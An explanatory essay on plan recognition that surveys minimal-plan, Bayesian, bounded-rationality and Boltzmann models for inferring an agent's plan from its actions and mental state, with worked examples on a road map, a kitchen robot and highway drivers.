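# Inferring an agent's plan from its beliefs, preferences and capabilities as well as its actions

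## What plan recognition is, and why plans differ from other patterns

Plan recognition is the task of inferring someone's plan from a partial view of their actions. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and it is now one branch of a larger field that builds models of other agents in order to predict them. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys that field. A dialogue system, for example, has to work out what a caller is trying to get done, and a driverless car has to anticipate what the vehicle in the next lane will do.

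*Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for AI researchers (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), gives the example of Alice, who is making breakfast with a robot's help. She will have either coffee, which takes a mug and ground beans, or juice, which takes a glass and pressed oranges. When Alice reaches for a mug, the robot can infer that she is making coffee and start grinding the beans before she asks.

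Alice is the actor here, the agent whose plan is being inferred. The robot is the observer, the person or program that infers it. Her plan is the course of action she intends to carry out for some end, whether or not it would work. Making coffee is still her plan if, unknown to her, the beans ran out yesterday.

The mug is evidence from Alice's actions, but the robot might have had other evidence before she moved. Perhaps it knew that she dislikes juice, thinks there are no oranges left, or has never learned to use the press. Any of these would make coffee the better guess. They are facts about her preferences (what she wants), beliefs (what she thinks the world is like and how it works) and capabilities (the actions she thinks she can take), which together make up her mental state.

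The name "plan recognition" has covered several tasks, and Mirsky and colleagues distinguish three. Activity recognition labels noisy sensor data, such as the part of a football video that shows a throw-in. Goal recognition infers only what the actor is trying to achieve. Plan recognition proper also infers which steps the actor has taken, which remain, and how they serve the goal. However, some papers with "plan recognition" in the title infer only goals.

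Plan recognition problems also differ in whether the actor cares about being understood. In keyhole recognition, a term that goes back to Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981, the actor ignores the observer, as if the observer were watching through a keyhole. In intended recognition, the actor chooses its actions partly to help the observer grasp the plan, as Alice would if she held up the mug and nodded at the grinder. In the adversarial case, the actor tries to hide its plan. Keyhole recognition is the main concern from here on.

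### Explaining actions with the fewest plans

In 1986, Henry Kautz and James Allen defined the problem for the field with a method that infers plans from actions alone. The observer starts with a library of plans and their steps, then looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for all the observed actions. A top-level plan is one that is not a step in a larger plan. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, illustrates the method with a library of four plans.

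| Top-level plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a check | Go to a bank |

Suppose the observer sees someone get a gun. In the library, hunting always involves getting a gun, but getting a gun doesn't imply hunting, so the observer can't deduce the person's plan. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every observed action belongs to some plan in it. Under that assumption, the person must be either hunting or robbing a bank, because those are the only plans in the library that include getting a gun.

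Then the person goes to a bank. Robbery would explain both actions, but so would a hunting trip plus an unrelated errand to cash a check. Kautz adds the assumption that the actor is pursuing as few top-level plans as the observations allow, and the robbery follows by deduction. Contrary information can override this assumption. If the observer knows there is no robbery, the smallest remaining explanation is the hunting trip and the errand.

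This approach has several advantages. The observer needs no numbers and can see exactly which assumptions a conclusion rests on. When several explanations tie for the fewest plans, the observer concludes only what they have in common. But counting plans ignores how common each plan is, so the observer would infer bank robbery when someone who owns a gun visits a bank, even in a town full of hunters.

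The same weakness appears when two explanations use the same number of plans. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, imagine an operator on a space station who opens an access panel and starts a generator. These steps fit a plan to produce more electrical power and a plan to produce more oxygen. Either plan explains the actions by itself, so counting plans cannot rank them. Pynadath and Wellman (1995), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, borrow an example in which Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He could be taking a trip or about to bomb a plane, and each explanation involves one plan. A rival rule from the period, which favours more general plans over specific ones, may not separate them either.

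Sometimes the observer can tell plans apart by waiting. If the station operator moves on to other work and never starts the oxygen generator, the power plan becomes more likely, and the model that Goldman and colleagues propose can account for such missing actions. Waiting helps little, though, if the observer wanted to know the plan in order to predict the next step.

### Prior probabilities and the odds form of Bayes' rule

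Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman addressed this problem by giving each plan a prior probability, its probability before the observer has seen the actions. People take trips far more often than they bomb aircraft, so Jack is probably taking a trip. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991), they first construct the plans that could explain the actions, then compute which is most probable. They gave a fuller account in 1993. Kautz had already acknowledged that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can capture which plans are more likely in advance.

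The calculation uses Bayes' rule, and for comparing two hypotheses the most convenient version is the one in odds. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $e$, the ordinary rule is

$$P(H \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior. $P(e \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(H \mid e)$ is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Write the rule out for two hypotheses, divide one line by the other, and $P(e)$ cancels:

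$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the observer can compare two plans without listing every other plan the actor might have had.

Invented numbers for the gun and bank example show how one plan can be a much less likely explanation than two. On a given day in hunting season, 1 resident in 50 goes hunting, 1 in 20 cashes a check, and 1 in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing a check are independent, 1 in 1,000 does both, so the prior odds of robbery against the two errands are 1 to 1,000. Both explanations involve getting a gun and going to a bank, so the likelihood ratio for those actions is 1 and observing them doesn't change the odds.

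Now the person pulls on a ski mask outside the bank. Suppose half of bank robbers would do this, and 1 in 1,000 hunters with a check to cash would. The likelihood ratio is 500, so the odds of robbery become 500 to 1,000, or 1 to 2. If these are the only two explanations, the probability of robbery has risen from about 0.1% to a third.

The same arithmetic shows why preferring fewer plans is often sensible. If every plan has the same small probability $p$ and actors adopt plans independently, a single plan has probability $p$ and a particular pair has probability $p^2$, so the single plan is $1/p$ times as likely. The preference is unreliable when some plans are thousands of times more common than others.

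Likelihoods also depend on how the evidence reached the observer. Charniak and Goldman (1989), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, noticed that people jump to conclusions more readily when reading than when watching. If a story mentions an old family pistol, readers suspect that a character will use it, but seeing the same pistol in a friend's house suggests very little. They explain the difference by saying that authors mention what is relevant. Suppose that an object with a role in a plan the story has already mentioned is $k$ times as likely to be mentioned as an arbitrary object. Then learning that the author mentioned an object multiplies the probability that it has such a role by $k$, which Charniak and Goldman guess is very large. In keyhole recognition, nobody has selected the facts for the observer, so this multiplier does not apply.

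### Plans as rational constructions

This leaves the question of where the priors come from. Charniak and Goldman wrote in 1989 that they would have liked to collect statistics for the probabilities they needed, but had no idea how. According to *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021), most probabilistic models of goal recognition allow for a prior, but virtually everyone still gives all goals equal probability. With equal priors, the odds depend only on the likelihoods, so if packing a bag and going to the airport fit a bombing as well as they fit a holiday, Jack's two plans are equally probable again.

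Good statistics would only partly help. A frequency for the whole population is the right prior when the observer knows nothing about the agent, but observers usually know something. If Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation, the bombing becomes much more plausible, and the frequency of bombings among all travellers doesn't reflect that.

Pynadath and Wellman's answer is to treat the prior as a summary of something further back. An actor has a mental state, forms a plan from it, and then acts on the plan. An observer who can see nothing of the mental state, or of the circumstances that shaped it, has to average over the possibilities:

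$$P(\text{plan}) = \sum_m P(\text{plan} \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ runs over the mental states the actor might have. The priors that Charniak and Goldman put on plans are averages of this sort with the sum already worked out. An observer who does learn something about $m$ can change the weights $P(m)$, and the probabilities of the plans change with them. Knowing about Jack's membership, the observer should give more weight to states in which he wants publicity for his group, knows about airport security and has been trained to conceal a bomb. (Pynadath and Wellman carry out the calculation with a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and the probabilistic dependences between them, for drivers on a highway.)

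The inference depends mostly on the term $P(\text{plan} \mid m)$, which is available only because of what plans are. Pynadath and Wellman identify two features of plans. First, plans are structured descriptions of action, ranging from a simple sequence of steps to something like a computer program. The observer should exploit that structure, but many other things are structured too, and any general technique for recognising patterns will also recognise plans that take the form of those patterns. Second, plans are rational constructions, which is what distinguishes plan recognition from pattern recognition in general. An agent constructs a plan because, given its beliefs and the actions it thinks it can take, it expects the plan to get it what it wants.

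Kautz points out that his theory also handles medical diagnosis if diseases take the place of plans and symptoms the place of actions. He rightly counts this generality as an advantage, but it also shows how little the theory uses what is peculiar to plans. Jack chose the airport as a means to an end, whereas influenza does not choose the fever that is evidence of it, and the virus has no beliefs or desires for a doctor to consider. Charniak and Goldman explained that their early program, by design, did not model how agents make decisions either, although it used probabilities throughout.

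An observer can take circumstances into account without any theory of rational choice. In their space station example, Goldman and colleagues link events directly to goals, so that a drop in the oxygen level makes the operator more likely to adopt the goal of raising it. This may be enough for a small, well-understood setting, but someone has to think of every link in advance and put a number on it. If the observer instead assumes that the operator wants to keep breathing and chooses actions accordingly, the link between falling oxygen and the oxygen plan follows from that assumption, and so do links that nobody thought to write down. Psychologists have also taken this approach. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005) model how people interpret one another's behaviour on the assumption that agents tend to act rationally toward their goals, given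 the constraints of their surroundings.

How much an observer gains from knowing the mental state therefore depends on what "rational" means. Pynadath and Wellman write that "the degree of constraint depends on the power of the rationality theory we adopt." A rationality theory is a rule that links each mental state to the plans an actor would form from it, or to their probabilities. An observer who assumes only that actors avoid plans they believe to be hopeless can rule out very few candidates. If the observer instead assumes that actors always choose the plan that best serves their preferences, given what they believe, there may be only one candidate left, but the observer will be badly misled if the actor doesn't choose that way.

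## How mental state and rationality limit the plans an actor could form

For a given mental state $m$, a rationality theory gives either a set of permitted plans or a probability for every plan. The probabilities can be used directly as $P(\text{plan} \mid m)$. A set is less informative because it only determines that plans outside it have probability zero. The observer has to decide separately how to divide the probability among the plans inside.

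An actor's mental state limits the plans it could form by determining which actions a plan can contain, where the actor expects those actions to lead, and which outcomes it wants. A theory of rationality limits them further by specifying how good a plan must look to the actor before the actor will form it. Some theories allow any plan that works, others allow only the best one, and several in between describe particular ways an actor can fall short of the best plan.

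### Permitting some plans and forbidding others

*A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions* (Jérôme Lang, 2004) compares four theories on a map of nine places, A to I. Roads join A to B, C, D and F. C also has roads to D and E, G has roads to D, E and I, and H has roads to F and I. The actor starts at A, knows the map and wants to reach one place. Suppose the observer knows this place is G.

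The most lenient theory permits any plan that reaches the goal. Here it rules out almost nothing, because every road runs both ways and the actor can always turn back. Even a trip to B, which is a dead end, could be the start of a successful plan. The theory would rule out a first move only if the actor could never reach G afterwards, such as taking a one-way road to a place with no exit.

A stricter theory rules out any plan with useless steps, meaning steps the actor could delete and still reach the goal by taking the rest in the same order. This excludes the trip to B and the route ACDG, leaving three routes: ADG (2 moves), ACEG (3 moves) and AFHIG (4 moves). ACDG is excluded because deleting "go to C" leaves "go to D, go to G", which still works. This assumes that "go to D" is the same action wherever the actor starts from. If going to D from A and going to D from C were different actions,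 ACDG and ADCEG would both be allowed.

Lang's next theory forbids a plan if another successful plan uses no action more often and at least one action less often. Since the order of steps doesn't matter, this theory forbids some plans that the ban on useless steps permits. Suppose the action sequences *abac* and *aabbcc* both reach a goal. The longer one has an extra *b* and an extra *c*, so this theory forbids it. But the ban on useless steps may permit it, because *aabbcc* has no *a* after a *b* and so can't be turned into *abac* by deleting steps. On the map, the two theories permit the same three routes to G.

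The strictest theory permits only the cheapest plans. If every move costs the same, that leaves ADG.

Lang proves that a stricter theory, one that forbids every plan another forbids, permits only next moves that the other also permits. By his definitions, the theories permit the following plans, from strictest to most lenient: minimum-cost plans, plans with the fewest occurrences of each action, plans with no useless steps, and any plan that reaches the goal. His corollary reverses the middle two, but deleting a useless step lowers one action's count and raises none, so the theory that counts actions must be the stricter. For an actor at A who wants to reach G, the strictest theory permits only D as a first move, the middle two permit C, D or F, and the most lenient permits all four roads.

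### What an indirect route could mean

An actor who takes ACEG makes one more move than necessary. Lang interprets a theory that permits this in three ways. The actor may reason perfectly but not care how long the route is. It may prefer short routes but sometimes fail to find them. Or the roads may differ in difficulty, perhaps because the road from D to G is steep. In that case the actor takes the easiest route, but the observer can't tell which one that is without knowing how difficult each road is.

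The readings permit the same plans, but new information would affect them differently. Learning what the roads cost would justify an observer in switching to the cheapest-plan theory if the actor was minimising cost all along, but not if the actor is bad at finding short routes.

For an actor who overlooks short routes, Lang suggests a compromise that also rules out a plan when some other plan is *much* shorter. The observer picks a ratio ρ between 0 and 1 and rules out a plan if another successful plan is at most ρ times as long. With ρ = 0.6, the observer keeps ACEG, because ADG is two-thirds as long, but rules out AFHIG, because ADG is only half as long. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) applies a similar tolerance to goals. An observer should keep a goal if some plan for it fits the observations and is no more wasteful than the plan that actually produced them.

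### Sticking to a plan or making a new one

A rationality theory must also specify when the actor plans. Some actors choose a plan at the start and carry it out without reconsidering, while others reconsider after every step and choose the best way to continue. Once an actor has done something odd, an observer's predictions can depend heavily on which kind of actor it is.

Suppose the goal is E and the actor has moved from A to F. The shortest route was ACE, so an actor who follows only the shortest plans and never reconsiders would not have gone to F. An observer who assumes this kind of actor therefore cannot predict its next move. An actor who reconsiders will see that going back through A takes three moves, while going on through H, I and G takes four, so the observer should expect it to turn round.

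If we assume that plans contain no useless steps, rather than that they are optimal, an actor who sticks to its plan must be following AFHIGE. A plan to visit F and come straight back would contain useless steps, so the actor's next move is to H. An actor who reconsiders could go to H or back to A.

Lang finds the predictions for actors who stick to their plans more intuitive, but sometimes no permitted plan fits the actor's moves. He therefore proposes assuming that the actor sticks to its plan until this happens, and then that it reconsiders. This is sensible, but it breaks the nesting result, which Lang also states for the combined rule, because a stricter theory can now permit a move that a more lenient one forbids. When the actor is at F and heading for E, no plan fits under the stricter cheapest-plan theory, so it assumes that the actor reconsiders and predicts A. A plan still fits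 under the more lenient ban on useless steps, which therefore predicts H.

### Boltzmann rationality

A theory that only permits or forbids has no way to express that ACEG is slightly odd and AFHIG odder still. Boltzmann rationality does this by making better plans exponentially more probable. If $c(\pi)$ is the cost the actor expects from plan $\pi$, then

$$P(\pi \mid m) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\beta c(\pi')}}$$

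where the sum runs over all the plans under consideration. For an actor with graded preferences, the plan's utility takes the place of $-c(\pi)$. The parameter β sets how reliably the actor picks the best plan. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as β grows the choice approaches the cheapest plan every time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant and describe this as the most popular model of noisy choice in work that infers preferences from behaviour.

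Dividing the formula for one plan by the formula for another makes it easier to see what β does:

$$\frac{P(\pi_1 \mid m)}{P(\pi_2 \mid m)} = e^{\beta\,(c(\pi_2) - c(\pi_1))}$$

Each extra move divides a route's probability by $e^\beta$, which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 20 when β = 3.

The three routes to G that have no useless steps each begin with a different move, so the probability of each first move is the probability of its route. Three routes without useless steps also lead to H. One takes 2 moves and begins with F, one takes 4 and begins with D, and one takes 5 and begins with C.

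| Theory | D first, goal G | C first, goal G | F first, goal G | F first, goal H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes equally likely | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.844 |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| Cheapest only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a move to F is equally probable whether the actor wants G or H, so an observer would learn nothing about the goal from that move. At β = 1, the move is about nine times as probable when the actor wants H as when it wants G. The rows differ only in the assumption about how the actor chooses, since the map, the actor's beliefs and the observed step are the same in both.

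β can be interpreted only if the units of cost are known, because measuring the same routes in half-moves would double every cost and halve the β needed for the same behaviour. The formula also depends on the difference in cost rather than the ratio, so it treats one wasted move as equally improbable on a journey of two moves and a journey of two hundred, which is hard to believe of most travellers. Lang's ρ instead uses the ratio of lengths.

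The observer also has to decide whether the actor is choosing between whole plans or between single actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applies the rule to one action at a time. An observer can do the same on Lang's map by scoring each first move on the length of the shortest route that begins with it. At β = 1, an actor heading to G then moves first to D with probability 0.610, to C with probability 0.225, and to F or B with probability 0.083 each. B is a dead end, but it is as likely as F because going to B, coming back and taking ADG also takes four moves. An observer who considered only routes without useless steps would have given B a probability of zero.

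Much of the work on recognising goals from the cost of plans depends on some version of this idea. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) sets the probability of a plan, given a goal, by comparing the plan's efficiency with a baseline of rationality, ideally the best plan for that goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) similarly describes the cost-based approach as treating observations that fit a nearly optimal plan for a goal as evidence that the actor is pursuing it.

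### Good enough plans and unfinished searches

Boltzmann rationality assumes that an actor is more likely to choose better plans, as if it had evaluated every plan correctly and erred only when picking one. Real actors often err earlier, because they haven't worked everything out.

Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices carry out the calculations that standard economic theory requires. He proposed that they examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, meaning that it meets their aspiration level. Economists now call this satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to see whether someone would offer $25,000. The actor may also consider only some of the available options.

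Suppose an actor on Lang's map will accept any route to G of three moves or fewer. This rules out starting with F or B but permits both ADG and ACEG. If the actor checks the roads out of A in alphabetical order, it rejects B, accepts C and stops looking. It will always take ACEG, the longer route, whereas a Boltzmann-rational actor would favour ADG at any β above zero.

An observer can therefore predict a satisficer exactly if they know the aspiration level and the order of search, but can predict very little if they know neither. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another, and Simon wrote that when there are several, we have no theory to predict which the player will find first. House sales are easier to predict because the offers arrive in a definite order. Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall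 when they are scarce, which is plausible but gives the observer another unknown. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon’s bounded rationality*, note that the meaning of satisficing varies so much with context that it may be unclear what behaviour would count against it.

Limiting how much an actor can search is a more specific way to model one who stops thinking early. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor who explores a random number of possible situations, settles on a promising one and sets off towards it. The actor searches again when its partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Very long plans are rare because they take a lot of searching to find, and very short ones can be rare because they don't help much. The search is slightly random and favours situations that seem to lie on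 an easy path to the goal.

The model can explain behaviour that would baffle an observer who assumes the actor has a complete plan. In one example, an actor wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It heads for the gem, then has to turn back for a key to the second door. In another, the actor needs to collect two other keys first, but it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem and can then never reach it. Every theory on Lang's list requires the plan to reach the goal, so an observer using any of them could not explain the failed attempt as an attempt to get the blue gem. Boltzmann rationality has the same problem if the observer applies it only to plans that succeed.

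Many actions remain improbable even when the actor's search is limited. Spending the key is understandable because a quick search would suggest that it helps. But walking away from every gem, with no key in that direction, would look pointless even after very little thought.

### Systematic biases

Other mistakes have a consistent direction. Chan and colleagues describe several by modifying the standard equation for optimal choice. They call the rationality theory a planner: a function that takes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and returns a policy, which tells the actor what to do in every situation. A perfectly rational planner finds the value $V(s)$ of each situation $s$ from the Bellman equation:

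$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

The actor considers each action $a$ and the situations $s'$ it might lead to. It adds the immediate reward $r$ to the value of the new situation, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ because it comes later, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, and changing other parts of the equation gives a range of biases.

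| Part of the equation | Bias | How the actor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities $P$ | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Probabilities $P$ | Optimism | Overrates the chance of good outcomes |
| Reward $r$ | Loss aversion | Gives losses more weight than equal gains |
| Sum of reward and later value | Duration neglect | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
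| Discount $\gamma$, or the number of steps considered | Short-sightedness | Gives later rewards too little weight, or none |
| Form of the discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply over the near future and gently after that |

A bias can rule out plans that a rational actor would choose. In one example, an actor on a small grid can reach a nearby reward worth 1 or detour around a hole to a more distant reward worth 4. The rational actor takes the detour, but an actor who looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward whenever it is worth anything at all. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would have to infer from this choice that the actor valued the two rewards about equally.

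Lang treats stricter theories as describing more rational actors, with the optimal-plan theory describing a perfectly rational one. But a strict theory can also describe an actor with limited rationality, such as a short-sighted one. If the observer knows how far ahead this actor looks, its behaviour is as predictable as a perfect reasoner's, because the theory still leaves only one or a few plans, even though they aren't very good.

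The table also shows that the line between a mental state and a rationality theory is partly a choice about how to describe the agent. An optimist could be someone who reasons badly from accurate beliefs, or someone who reasons well from false beliefs about the odds. The observer can use either description, but using both would count the optimism twice.

### What a strong theory risks

A theory that permits few plans makes precise predictions, and a single step can refute it. Suppose the actor on Lang's map goes from A to D and then to C, and the observer doesn't know the goal. If actors must take a shortest route, none of the nine places can be the goal, because no shortest route from A begins that way. If the observer instead forbids only useless steps and lets the actor reconsider, E is the only possible goal. The actor may have first planned to get there through G and then changed the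 plan. The theory that permits any solution is compatible with nearly anything the actor could do, so it wouldn't have predicted these moves.

Giarlotta and Petralia describe a simple measure from economics for scoring this trade-off, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. In its simplest form, it is the share of observations a theory gets right minus the share of possible outcomes it permits. A theory that permits every outcome is always right, so it scores zero.

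Four roads lead out of A, to B, C, D and F. For an actor heading to G, the shortest-route theory permits only the move to D, while the ban on useless steps permits moves to C, D and F. Each theory's score is the share of actors whose first move it permits minus the share of possible first moves it permits. If 90 actors in 100 go to D and the rest go to C or F, the shortest-route theory scores 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 and the ban on useless steps scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If only 45 in 100 go to D and the rest go to C or F, the scores are 0.20 and 0.25, so the ban scores higher. As long as nobody goes to B, the shortest-route theory scores higher whenever more than half of the actors go to D, so it can be the more useful theory even if it is wrong about nearly half of them.

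Boltzmann rationality gives every plan under consideration some probability, so observing one of those plans can't refute it outright. But the more confident a wrong prediction is, the more it counts against the value of β that produced it. With the goal at G, β = 3 gives a move to D 1.43 times the probability that β = 1 does, but β = 1 gives a move to F 38 times the probability that β = 3 does. An observer deciding between the two values would need to see eleven actors go by way of D to outweigh one who went by way of F.

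Baker and colleagues had people watch a figure move through a maze and judge which of several marked places it was heading for. In their models of these judgments, a parameter β sets how reliably the figure takes the best route to its goal. They note that a high β fits the shortest paths very well and erratic paths very poorly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well and none closely. The model that best matched people's judgments in the first experiment had a β of 2, but it also allowed the figure to change its goal along the way.

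An odd step tests a theory of rationality only in combination with the observer's assumptions about the actor's mind. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. If the observer assumes she had one fixed destination throughout, the only explanation is that she pursues her goals very erratically. But her behaviour would be perfectly sensible if she had changed her mind, or had posted a letter and gone on to her next errand. An observer who can always invent another errand will never have to give up the theory, so the observer must also consider how probable such explanations are. In the models that allow them, Baker and colleagues give changes of goal and intermediate errands their own prior probabilities.

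Another approach is to start with a strong theory and weaken it as the actor's behaviour gets stranger. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, point out that this is harder than it sounds when the goal is unknown. Peeling potatoes is efficient if the goal is boiled potatoes but not if it is fried eggs. But if the only possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, heating the oven is wasted effort for all three.

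In their measure of rationality, the observer takes each possible goal and divides the cost of the best plan for it by the cost of the best plan that also includes everything the actor has done so far. The highest result is the actor's score. An actor whose actions so far fit a best plan for at least one goal scores 1. The observer then sets β to this score raised to a power, which controls how quickly confidence falls as the score drops.

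Suppose the possible goals on Lang's map are E, G and H, each two moves from A, and the actor goes to B and comes back. The best complete journey to each goal now takes four moves, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Raising the score to a power of 2 lowers β from 1 to 0.25. If the observer uses that value for the three routes to G, the probability that the actor goes to D next falls from 0.665 to 0.419.

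Masters and Sardina show why a fixed β can be a problem. On a zigzagging path, a standard formula with β = 1 gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a few observations later, gave a different goal 0.99. Their adjusted formula gave less confident predictions as the path became more erratic. But a low rationality score doesn't explain the behaviour. They note that the actor might be drunk, trying to deceive the observer, or minimising costs that the observer hasn't anticipated.

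## Combining evidence about the mind with evidence from actions

Suppose the robot in Alice's kitchen hears her grumble about the empty fruit bowl, then sees her take a glass from the cupboard. The grumble suggests that she plans to make coffee, but the glass suggests juice. To weigh one against the other, the robot needs a rule that can use both evidence about her mind and evidence from her actions.

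Write $\pi$ for a plan, $o$ for the observed actions, $e$ for everything else the observer knows and $m$ for a mental state. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\pi \mid o, e) = \frac{P(o \mid \pi, e)\,P(\pi \mid e)}{P(o \mid e)}$$

The denominator is the same for every plan, so the observer can ignore it and rescale the answers at the end to add up to 1. The term $P(\pi \mid e)$ is the probability of the plan before the actor has done anything, and the observer finds it by averaging over mental states, as before:

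$$P(\pi \mid e) = \sum_m P(\pi \mid m, e)\,P(m \mid e)$$

Everything up to here is true of any plans and any evidence. The observer now makes two assumptions. One is that the plan alone fixes how likely the actions are, so that $P(o \mid \pi, e) = P(o \mid \pi)$. The other is that the evidence in $e$ bears on the plan only through the actor's mental state, so that $P(\pi \mid m, e) = P(\pi \mid m)$. Substituting both gives

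$$P(\pi \mid o, e) \propto P(o \mid \pi) \sum_m P(\pi \mid m)\,P(m \mid e)$$

To use the formula, the observer must know how people carry out plans, which gives $P(o \mid \pi)$, and something about this particular actor, which gives $P(m \mid e)$. The rationality theory gives the remaining term, $P(\pi \mid m)$.

Some invented numbers show how this works for Alice. If she thinks there are oranges, she makes juice with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. If she thinks there are none, she makes coffee. People making juice reach for a glass first with probability 0.9. People making coffee do so with probability 0.05, perhaps because they want some water.

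On an ordinary morning, the robot is 90% sure that Alice thinks there are oranges. The probability of juice is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and seeing the glass raises it to 0.95. After the grumble, the robot is only 10% sure that she thinks there are oranges, so the probability of juice starts at 0.06 and seeing the glass raises it to 0.53. Seeing the glass multiplies the odds of juice by 18 in both cases, but the odds start much lower after the grumble.

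The glass also raises the robot's estimate of the probability that Alice thinks there are oranges, from 0.10 to 0.55. She may have been grumbling about the bananas.

### From the world to the plan and back to the world

Pynadath and Wellman express these relationships as a Bayesian network with five parts, each of which influences the next. They fill in the parts for a driver on a three-lane highway.

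| Part | What it describes | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The world before the actor plans | Lane, position, speed, and which of the eight spaces around the car are clear |
| Mental state | Beliefs, preferences and capabilities | The exit and speed the driver wants, and whether the car is near that exit or going too slowly |
| Plan | What the actor intends to do | Stay in lane, move over one or two lanes, or pass, while speeding up, slowing down or holding steady |
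| Activity | The actions themselves | Two steps, each with a possible change of lane and speed |
| Effects | The world after each action | The car's new lane, position and speed |

Each part of the network has a table of its probabilities given whatever influences it. If the actor always forms the same plan from a given mental state, that plan has probability 1 in the table and the others have probability 0. The effects of an action depend on the starting situation as well as the action. For example, where a car ends up after moving one lane to the left depends on where it started.

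The network has no direct arrow from the context to the plan. Pynadath and Wellman explain this with Jack, the man who packs a bag and goes to the airport. If he were a terrorist, a diplomat on one of the flights would make that flight a more attractive target, but only if he knew about the diplomat. If he wrongly thought a diplomat was aboard, the observer would have to reason from that false belief.

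When the actor sees the relevant facts perfectly, its beliefs match the context, so the observer can leave them out of its model. Pynadath and Wellman do this for drivers, but still keep what the actor can see separate from what the observer can see, because the two may have different views of the same road.

Observers often can't see actions directly either. In the traffic network, all the evidence about what a driver has done comes from where the car ends up. Observations of the world are therefore evidence about both the actor's reasons and its actions. For example, a slow car ahead at the start gives the driver a reason to pass, and the driver's own car appearing in the next lane is a result of having moved. The observer has to keep track of when each fact held, because a gap in traffic is a reason for changing lanes if the driver saw it beforehand, but a consequence if the driver left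 it behind.

Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, had drawn the arrow in the opposite direction, from goals to context. Their method takes plans that a programmer wrote for a machine to carry out and converts them into a network for recognising those plans. In their example, a military scout tries to deal with an enemy only after sighting one. Their network makes the sighting depend on the goal, so if the scout is dealing with an enemy, there must be an enemy.

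With one goal and one condition, the direction of the link between them doesn't affect the answer, because $P(\text{goal})\,P(\text{condition} \mid \text{goal})$ and $P(\text{condition})\,P(\text{goal} \mid \text{condition})$ are equal. Pynadath and Wellman prefer the causal order because an actor's goals may interact, and they hope this order will let the network represent those interactions without many extra links.

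### A car moves to the right

Pynadath and Wellman consider a driver in the middle lane who sees the car behind move into the right lane. The other driver might be about to pass, or might be moving to the slower lane to stay there. A third possibility, leaving the highway, has a probability of only about 0.01. They calculate how the probabilities of the first two change as the observing driver learns more about the surrounding traffic.

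| What the observer knows | Lane shift | Pass | Odds of a pass to a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car behind has moved right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also, there is a car to our left | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Also, all the other spaces are clear | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.56 |

The car to our left multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.1, and the clear spaces multiply them by a further 1.4. The most probable plan changes from a shift to a pass, even though the other driver has done nothing new. The probability that the other driver's car will return to the middle lane at its next step also rises, from 0.34 to 0.51, once the observer sees the car to our left. This probability is slightly lower than that of a pass because a driver who intends to pass may have to wait for a gap.

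These changes come from the model's assumptions about what drivers want. It assumes they prefer to pass on the left, so a driver who could do that but moves right instead probably isn't passing. When another car blocks the left, the driver can only pass by moving right, so that movement is no longer evidence against a pass. The clear spaces presumably help because they let the driver finish the pass. An observer with no theory of why people change lanes would have no reason to consider the car on the left.

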